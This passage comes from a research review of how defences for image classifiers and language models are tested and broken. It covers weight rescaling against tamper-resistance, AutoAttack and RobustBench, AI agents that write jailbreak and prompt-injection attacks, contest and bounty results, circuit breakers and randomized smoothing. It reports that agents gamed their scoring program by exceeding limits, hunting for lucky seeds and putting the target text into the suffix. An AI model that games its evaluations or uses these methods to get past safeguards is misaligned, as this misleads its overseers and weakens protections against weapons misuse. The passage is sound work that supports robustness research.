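The rescaled model therefore gives exactly the same answers, but it learns differently. Suppose the query is 2 and the key is 3, so their product is 6. The gradient for the key equals the query, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one fine-tuning step on the key raises it to 3.02 and the product to 6.04. With α = 8, the query becomes 16 and the key 0.375, and the product is still 6. The same step now raises the key to 0.535 and the product to 8.56, a change 64 times as large. A step on the query instead changes the product 1/64 as much as it did before rescaling.

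Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio, then tested them on the training questions and on held-out questions. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Model | Scale α | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 (original) | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1 (original) | 68.9% | 60.0% |
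| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning in the same way made it look more resistant than the filtered model, although it had lost no knowledge. Slow learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, once they account for scale, filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering.

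That goes further than their results. A model can memorise the answers to its training questions, so the held-out questions are a better test of knowledge. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, though scores varied by several points between runs. The table also compares a filtered model at a favourable scale with an unfiltered one at its original scale, and rescaling might have helped the unfiltered model too. The attack was short and used plain gradient descent, and other fine-tuning methods may respond differently to scale. But rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no extra data, so any future test should include it.

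Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They construct a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the right answers, but whose other features let it learn them in a single step.

Glarou and Jaggi provided a partial independent check of token filtering by training their own version for comparison. In their models of about a billion weights, undoing token filtering took just over twice as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine at 1.8 billion weights, but the two teams' filters differed as well as their model sizes. No one appears to have published an outside attack on DETER, which dates only from November 2026. Its advantage is also that the model learns more slowly, and nobody has reported whether that advantage survives rescaling.

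## Standard attack suites and attacks written by AI

DETER is one of many defences that no outsider has yet attacked. Researchers design adaptive attacks by hand, and a new defence usually needs a new attack. The four re-tests of image defences covered 35 defences in all, while *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that researchers in the field posted more than 8,000 papers between 2018 and 2023. Designers who try to attack their own defence often miss its weakness, as Tramèr and colleagues found when they re-tested thirteen defences. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need no expert, first by choosing a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run, and later by having AI systems write the attacks.

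### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even defence designers who tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that worked without being tuned to each defence. They built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on an image classifier with the same settings every time.

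The most popular attack at the time, projected gradient descent, changes an image in the direction that increases the classifier's error, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit, and repeats. Its step size is fixed, and a badly chosen one can make a weak classifier look robust. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the error, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

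AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two measures of error, because the usual one, cross-entropy, can fail when a classifier is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy converts the scores to probabilities, which gives the correct class 87%. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change the classifier's answer on any image, but the probability would then be so close to 100% that the computer would round the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio,

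DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 when every score is multiplied by 100. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn. Against one defence by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89% with cross-entropy but reduced it to zero with this variant.

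The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the predicted class, and it succeeds against some classifiers with masked gradients. Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the scores closer to a misclassification. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

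Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components, all from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it fell from 64% to zero. For Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, it fell only from 47% to 44%. Researchers could thus use AutoAttack to distinguish many weak defences from stronger ones without studying how they worked.

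Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It combines four known attacks, so a high score shows only that a defence withstood those four.

### The RobustBench ranking

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the suite on submitted classifiers themselves, and also list the lowest accuracy reached by any other attack, including those contributed by outsiders. They flag a result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attacker who can see the gradient should not do worse than one who can't, so such a drop suggests gradient masking.

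Croce and colleagues added the flag after testing k-winners-take-all, the defence that deliberately made a classifier's response jagged. The best gradient-based attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32%, Square Attack alone reduced it to 20%, and the full suite reduced it to 18.5%. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

As of April 2026, the best classifier on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 photographs had 73.71% accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Its accuracy is much higher than the 44% that Madry and colleagues reported for theirs, but the attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the photographs it normally gets right.

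Robust classifiers also lose some accuracy on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all the classifiers in this ranking with similar networks trained without attack examples, and found that the robust classifiers were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

The ranking provides little evidence about attack-agnostic defences, because its leading entries rely on adversarial training. Croce and colleagues also exclude classifiers that generally have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation while classifying an image, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. This rules out rounding filters, random resizing, Defense-GAN and the usual diffusion purifiers. A good AutoAttack score in a purifier's own paper is therefore less reliable than the same score for an adversarially trained classifier.

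### How a weak defence can pass

Some defences that RobustBench accepts have also received scores that overstate their robustness. Three entries add a component to a classifier that someone else had already made robust. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, using the lowest known figure for each original classifier.

| Addition | Original classifier | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
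|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier classifier | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Each addition seemed to improve robustness by one to five points under AutoAttack, but the improvement disappeared under better attacks. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the classifier's internal activity, which can hide the gradient much as rounding does. Testers got around this with BPDA, which ignores such a step when computing the gradient. They added attack images made for the original classifier when testing the neural ODE.

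*MeanSparse* (2024) had tested an adaptive attack on a smaller classifier and still reported a significant gain. Bunzel still cites the uncorrected figure, calling MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model and giving its accuracy under attack as 75.28%.

Boytsov and colleagues showed that the error can be much larger for a defence outside the suite's assumptions. They placed an image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the new network, with a very small learning rate and for no more than one pass through the data. The combined model masked gradients strongly, although it contained no rounding or other non-differentiable step. Square Attack could still partly succeed, so they built three of these models and chose one at random for each query, which defeated Square Attack too.

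One version, built on an adversarially trained classifier, had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17 points above the best figure on RobustBench. An attack designed for the system reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. RobustBench would have rejected the system because it is randomised, but people who run AutoAttack themselves get only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss. The warning recommends a version of the suite for randomised defences, but that version uses only gradient-based attacks, which this system resists.

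A designer can produce a defence like this unintentionally by adjusting it until AutoAttack fails. Croce and colleagues anticipated this problem and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, but writing them still required experts.

### Searching for an adaptive attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate some of that expert work. They noticed that handmade attacks reuse the same parts and sorted these parts into three groups: search methods and their settings, measures of error, and ways of making a copy of the defended model easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA.

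Given a new defence, the program first finds the alteration to the model that most helps a default attack. It then tries attacks with different search methods and measures of error on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more images until one remains. It sets aside the images on which that attack succeeds and looks for another attack that works on the rest. The program uses the altered model only to find candidate images, which it then checks against the real defence.

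In tests on 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack against ten of them, and about as many or slightly more against the rest. It could only combine parts that people had supplied. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that inventing truly new attacks required too much creativity to be fully automated.

### AI agents that break image defences

Language models can also read a defence's code and decide how to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 image defences. Of these, 51 use the code researchers released with their papers or other people's versions of it. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose writers reimplemented published defences as simply as possible.

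The AI agent receives the defence's code, a limit on how much each pixel may change, and 1,000 images to alter. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. They had the agent work in four steps:

1. Get the defended classifier to take an image and return its scores.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has a usable gradient.
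3. Take one step along the gradient to check that it leads towards adversarial images.
4. Repeat such steps to produce a full attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, broke 18 of the 24 textbook-style defences. Of the 51 defences from research code, it says the model broke nine in one place and six in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the textbook-style defences but 11 of those from research code. The conference version of the paper adds newer results.

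| Attacker | Textbook-style defences broken | Research-code defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The low scores on research code do not show that those defences were robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, getting the classifier to work in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version did not have. An automatic test might report such an error as robustness, though an expert would not.

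These scores are from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a 2026 model's result on the benchmark. Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

### AI agents that invent attacks on language models

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write general attack algorithms, not just attacks on one defence. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 published GCG-style methods, which search for a suffix that makes a language model produce a chosen text. It also received their results and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. In each run, the agent went through about 100 rounds of proposing a method, coding it, testing it and studying the result.

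One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The agent developed its attacks using a single harmful request, and the experimenters tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 19 of the 40 past the safeguard, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs got 30 and 32.

The other main test was harder because the agent never saw the target. It developed methods that forced three unrelated models to produce random strings of tokens. The experimenters then used the best of these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The attack succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after its settings were tuned automatically. However, the attack only had to make the model print the word "Hacked" instead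 of following the user's instruction.

The agent improved mostly by combining known methods and adjusting their settings, much as Yao and colleagues' program did. The agent did far worse when it started with only GCG and had to find any other methods itself. But recombining known methods was enough to beat every method in the collection, so a defence tested only against published attacks may be weaker than it looks.

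All these attacks need access to the target model's internals. They also place no limit on how strange the suffix may look, so a windowed perplexity filter would probably block many of them. A tester could test this by adding the filter to the scoring program, so that the agent searches for attacks that evade it.

Agents can also exploit the scoring program. In one run, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it exceeded the permitted suffix length, searched for lucky random seeds and started each attempt from the previous best suffix. These tricks improved its score during development but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 took a different shortcut by starting the search with the target text already in the suffix. Anyone testing a defence with agents therefore needs to check the attacks on cases the agents have not seen.

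*Claudini* proposes such agents as the minimum test for any new defence. They would improve on a fixed suite because they could adapt the attack to each defence. But an agent's failure to break a defence would still prove little, since another agent might succeed.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, found large differences of this kind. Language models attacked AI agents in 21 scenarios, and three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Each attacker had 15 rounds and could change its approach after seeing the defender's replies, while the defender treated every round as a new conversation. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first round, but 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15.

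Some of that increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Either way, a test that allows only one attempt greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

An overall success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4 overall, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

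Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacker model, with no human expert involved, and within days found failures in every category of harm it tested. On matched attacks, Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, lost most of that improvement. Automated attackers make it practical to repeat the test for each new version.

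## Search attacks, human contests and bug bounties on language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using both automated and human attackers. Their attacks got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the designers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

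### A common attack loop

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps. The attacker proposes texts, scores the defended system's responses, selects the most promising texts, and updates how it writes new ones. Nasr and colleagues used GCG, the gradient version, against only one defence, because small changes of wording affect a language model unpredictably and make gradients an unreliable guide.

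In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It reads the defence paper's explanation of its method, then has five rounds to write an attack, receive the response and a score, and try again. It goes through 32 such sessions for each request, and training adjusts its weights towards the attempts that scored best. Against one defence, Data Sentinel, the attacker made no progress at first, so a shorter test would have made the defence look sound. It then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

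The search version keeps a pool of attack texts. At each step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them based on the results of earlier attempts. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100–200.

Automated attackers can exploit the scoring, as the agents in *Claudini* did. One learned to repeat a target phrase so often that the defended model was likely to echo it, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

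### Defences built with and without attack examples

Only some of the twelve defences are attack-agnostic, even in the weak sense that their designers used no attack examples. Three clearly qualify, all of them defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from instructions hidden in the outside material.

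Seven others rely on attack examples. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model itself to ignore injected instructions, and RPO tunes a protective prompt against known jailbreaks. Data Sentinel, which was trained against simulated attackers, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders cannot classify it. The classification of the remaining defence, circuit breakers, is disputed.

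Nasr and colleagues tested seven of these defences on the same agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and did simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows how often the agent succeeded at ordinary tasks, then how often a fixed attack and the search attack succeeded.

| Defence | Uses attack examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
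| Spotlighting | no | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | no | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| MELON | no | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PromptGuard | yes | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | yes | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | yes | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | unknown | 59% | 28% | 90% |

Building defences from attack examples made little difference. PIGuard did best against the search attack, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The others also failed. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported that a fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel and made the protected model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an unprotected model.

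Some of the original figures looked good for reasons unrelated to the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 1% of the time against Meta SecAlign with Spotlighting, but its success rate without Spotlighting was already just 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack.

Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, because the search happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. Knowing how MELON worked let the attacker write instructions that applied only to the user's real task. This raised the rate to 95%, so most of the success came from persistent searching rather than knowledge of the defence.

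The results were less one-sided on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded on it, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues made only one run per scenario and expect that repeated runs would raise these rates. Results varied considerably between runs, so part of the apparent protection may be luck.

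The study also left out a type of defence that would probably have done better. Systems such as CaMeL plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any outside material, so injected text cannot change the plan. The attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. But without them, the study covers only defences meant to recognise or resist malicious text, not those that limit what such text can affect.

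### The contest

To test attacks by humans, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an agent would encounter during its task, then watched its reasoning and actions. They beat every challenge, although the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to zero on a few of them.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

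The contest was not strictly adaptive, because the organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. Participants succeeded by watching the agent and adjusting their text, so they would probably have done better with a description of the defence.

The prizes also make the contest's success rates hard to interpret. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest on each challenge won $200, which encouraged participants to keep resubmitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Spotlighting helped the attackers. MELON had the clearest benefit, reducing the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. An attacker would need many more attempts to get past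 MELON, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks against it across all the models.

### Other tests on agents

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reached a similar result on eight defences and two agents built on small open models. The attackers could see the internals of both the agent and the defence, and their success rate exceeded 50% in every case. A trained detector caught 61% of plain injections on each agent. After the attackers optimised against it, it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

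Paraphrasing is a more attack-agnostic defence, in which a model rewords outside text to break up optimised strings. Strings optimised without regard to this defence succeeded 53% of the time on one agent and 8% on the other. The attackers then added another string that led the paraphraser to reproduce the attack, which raised the rates to 79% and 54%. The study tested each defence alone and did not measure its effect on ordinary tasks. Its attacks also generally succeeded more often than plain injections had with no defence, so the high rates partly reflect a stronger attack.

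*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extends this work to agents that browse the web. Its attacks used pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in, verification or permission requests but lead to a harmful page or download. A language model that knew how the defence worked revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack counted as successful if the agent downloaded the file, typed something into the attacker's sign-in page or granted the permission.

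The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also read the page's code. But the original pop-ups had already succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most defences did not stop them either. Adaptation mattered mainly for the few defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots, had limited the original attack's success rate to 16% on one type of agent and 24% on the other. The adaptive attack raised these rates to 81% and 78%. SnapGuard's earlier results were partly accidental, because plain borders in many of the test screenshots had triggered its alarm.

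Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own pop-ups. It then stopped every attack, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 77% for the other agents, up from 1% before retraining. The test appears to have used the original pop-ups, so it doesn't show whether attackers could adapt to the retrained detector.

As with image defences, a fair test compares the defended model with the undefended one, as Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in a survey of jailbreak research. They tested defences on two small models with nine attacks and found that the benefit depended heavily on the model and the attack. Some defences made an agent's final answer safe while its planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe, so a test that checks only the answer can miss a successful attack.

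### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) explicitly claimed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that their defence is attack-agnostic. They reasoned that a model has to enter certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whichever prompt led it there, and that if training disrupts those states, the developer should not need to anticipate the prompt.

The training uses harmful text x_s and ordinary text x_r, and compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. If h₀ and h are the internal representations of a text in the original and the new model, training minimises

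c_s · max(0, cos(h₀(x_s), h(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original representation of a harmful text is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, so training continues to push them apart. At (0, 1) the cosine is 0 and training stops pushing them apart. The other term keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on changing the harmful representations and ends with the two terms weighted equally. After training, a model that starts a harmful answer should break off into a refusal or nonsense.

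On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten tests, nine of which used an attack. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with R2D2, which trains a model against GCG. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2, but the PAIR attack succeeded 59.9% of the time. Against circuit breakers, the rates were 11.2% and 23.3%. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% success rate against R2D2.

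Circuit breakers are trained on text containing harmful content, not jailbreak prompts, so Nasr and colleagues are not quite right to class them with the defences trained on existing attacks. But Zou and colleagues did use a fixed set of jailbreaks to choose the training settings, and protection was best for the kinds of harm that the training text covered. They limited their claim to harmful content and single-turn conversations (one prompt and one reply).

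The first re-test, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), came within weeks. Zou and colleagues had included an attack that directly adjusts the numbers representing the prompt's tokens, without having to find real words that produce them. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 15.7% on Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler found these rates suspiciously low for an attack with no limit on its changes. The same sign had shown that Defense-GAN's test was faulty.

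Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimisation method and the starting text, which raised success to 51.7% and 57.2%. They then sampled 20 answers for each request during the attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, which raised the rate to 100% on both models. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. They acknowledge that the attack is unrealistic for closed models because it needs access to the model's internals. The result refutes the claim about this attack but doesn't show that a written prompt would work.

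Written prompts did succeed in a 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, in which experienced testers attacked defences that the study too described as attack-agnostic. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes and only a chat window. They succeeded on 51.7% of requests against circuit breakers, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. A successful attack took 14 minutes on average. Against Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with related methods, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate for nearly every attack on Cygnet.

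Over 90% of the successful attacks in the whole study took more than one turn, so most of them fell outside the limits Zou and colleagues had set. That objection doesn't apply to Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, which refined individual prompts and succeeded on every request they tried.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's internal activity. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed it for failures that developers cannot foresee, but did not test it on jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted it for that purpose. If f is the early part of the model and g the rest, the simulated attacker looks for a small internal change δ that makes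 a harmful answer ỹ more likely:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The developer then trains the model to give a safe answer despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues applied such changes at four layers at once. The method needs no jailbreak prompts, but it assumes that a jailbreak acts like a limited internal change that pushes the model towards the kinds of harmful answer in the training set.

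On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with refusal training and a related form of adversarial training. The success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. They claimed improved robustness to unseen jailbreaks, but not immunity, and reported finding working jailbreaks by hand.

The human testers in the study by Li and colleagues succeeded on 75.4% of requests, compared with 10.0% for the six automated attacks combined. Latent adversarial training was about as strong as circuit breakers against the automated attacks, but clearly weaker against people. Li and colleagues caution that the comparison between people and software is uneven, because people could hold a conversation with the model and some of the automated attacks had access to its internals.

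*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) attributes its predecessor's weakness to the narrow range of harmful behaviour that the simulated attacker produces during training. Its method elicits more varied harmful answers without choosing them in advance, and the paper reports substantially better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. No outside group appears to have published a re-test.

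### Bounties on deployed safeguards

Most of these re-tests used research defences, often on small open models, but Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack safeguards intended for its own products. Its constitutional classifiers screen exchanges with its model Claude, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. Like data filtering, this approach starts from a list of dangerous subjects, so Anthropic can write the rules without predicting what form an attack will take. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

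Anthropic ran a two-month bounty on a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, the reward was $15,000 and nobody got answers to all ten. The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, checked against hours reported by participants.

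A public challenge then ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single "universal" jailbreak. The earlier two-month contest had fewer participants and produced no such jailbreak, but the two contests are not directly comparable because the earlier one tested a prototype and used a different number of questions.

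These contests still provide evidence rarely available from laboratory tests. Participants can invent methods, hold long conversations and attack the whole system, and the hours they spend give a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. Li and colleagues' testers typically needed 14 minutes to break circuit breakers, whereas Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks. The difference is partly due to the rules, because the testers had to obtain one harmful answer at a time and Anthropic's participants needed ten. But the gap is so large that the classifiers probably made attacks much harder.

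Counting only universal jailbreaks as successes overstates how well a safeguard prevents single leaks. A participant who obtained detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would still have failed. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it considers them the most likely to enable serious harm. This is reasonable if a weapon requires many steps, but an attacker who lacks only one piece of information needs much less than a universal jailbreak.

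Money affects who takes part and for how long. Spread over 3,000 hours, a $15,000 reward comes to $5 an hour, and someone with a working jailbreak might prefer to keep it secret. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later announced a higher reward, up to $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Contests also don't measure how much a safeguard hinders other users, so one that refused every request could win. In the web-agent tests, the retrained detector stopped every attack largely because it treated harmless pop-ups as suspicious too.

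Even the number of attempts depends on the organisers' choices. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the next version, used eight questions and gave participants direct access to the defended model. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of one from the unprotected model, so a less detailed but still useful answer could count as a failure. The paper counted a user's queries only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people who had joined to use the model for other purposes. This rule would also exclude anyone skilled enough to avoid refusals.

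## Proofs by randomized smoothing

Unlike contests and attack programs, a certificate can rule out a better attack within the set of changes it covers. Randomized smoothing is a common way to produce certificates for large image classifiers. Its guarantees hold for any change of limited size, "no matter its source", as *RRISE* (2026) puts it. The open questions are how large a change the proof covers, how much accuracy is lost, and how much computing time is needed.

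### Voting on noisy copies

The defender starts with an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a "smoothed" classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In the ideal version, with unlimited copies,

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is noise that changes each number in the image by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

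Lecuyer and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a vote resists small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest guarantee that anyone can derive from the vote alone. If f gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

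can alter g's answer. The length of a change is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one number from black to white, or shift 1,000 numbers by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. The noise is far larger. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 194. Cohen and colleagues say the noise drowns out the attacker's change.

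To prove the formula, they looked for the worst base classifier that is consistent with the vote. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The worst case is a flat border at right angles to δ, with every wrong answer on the far side. Only the noise along that one direction then matters. If 1% of the copies lie beyond the border, it is 2.326 standard deviations away, which is 1.163 when σ = 0.5. After the attacker's change, the share of copies that still get the original answer is

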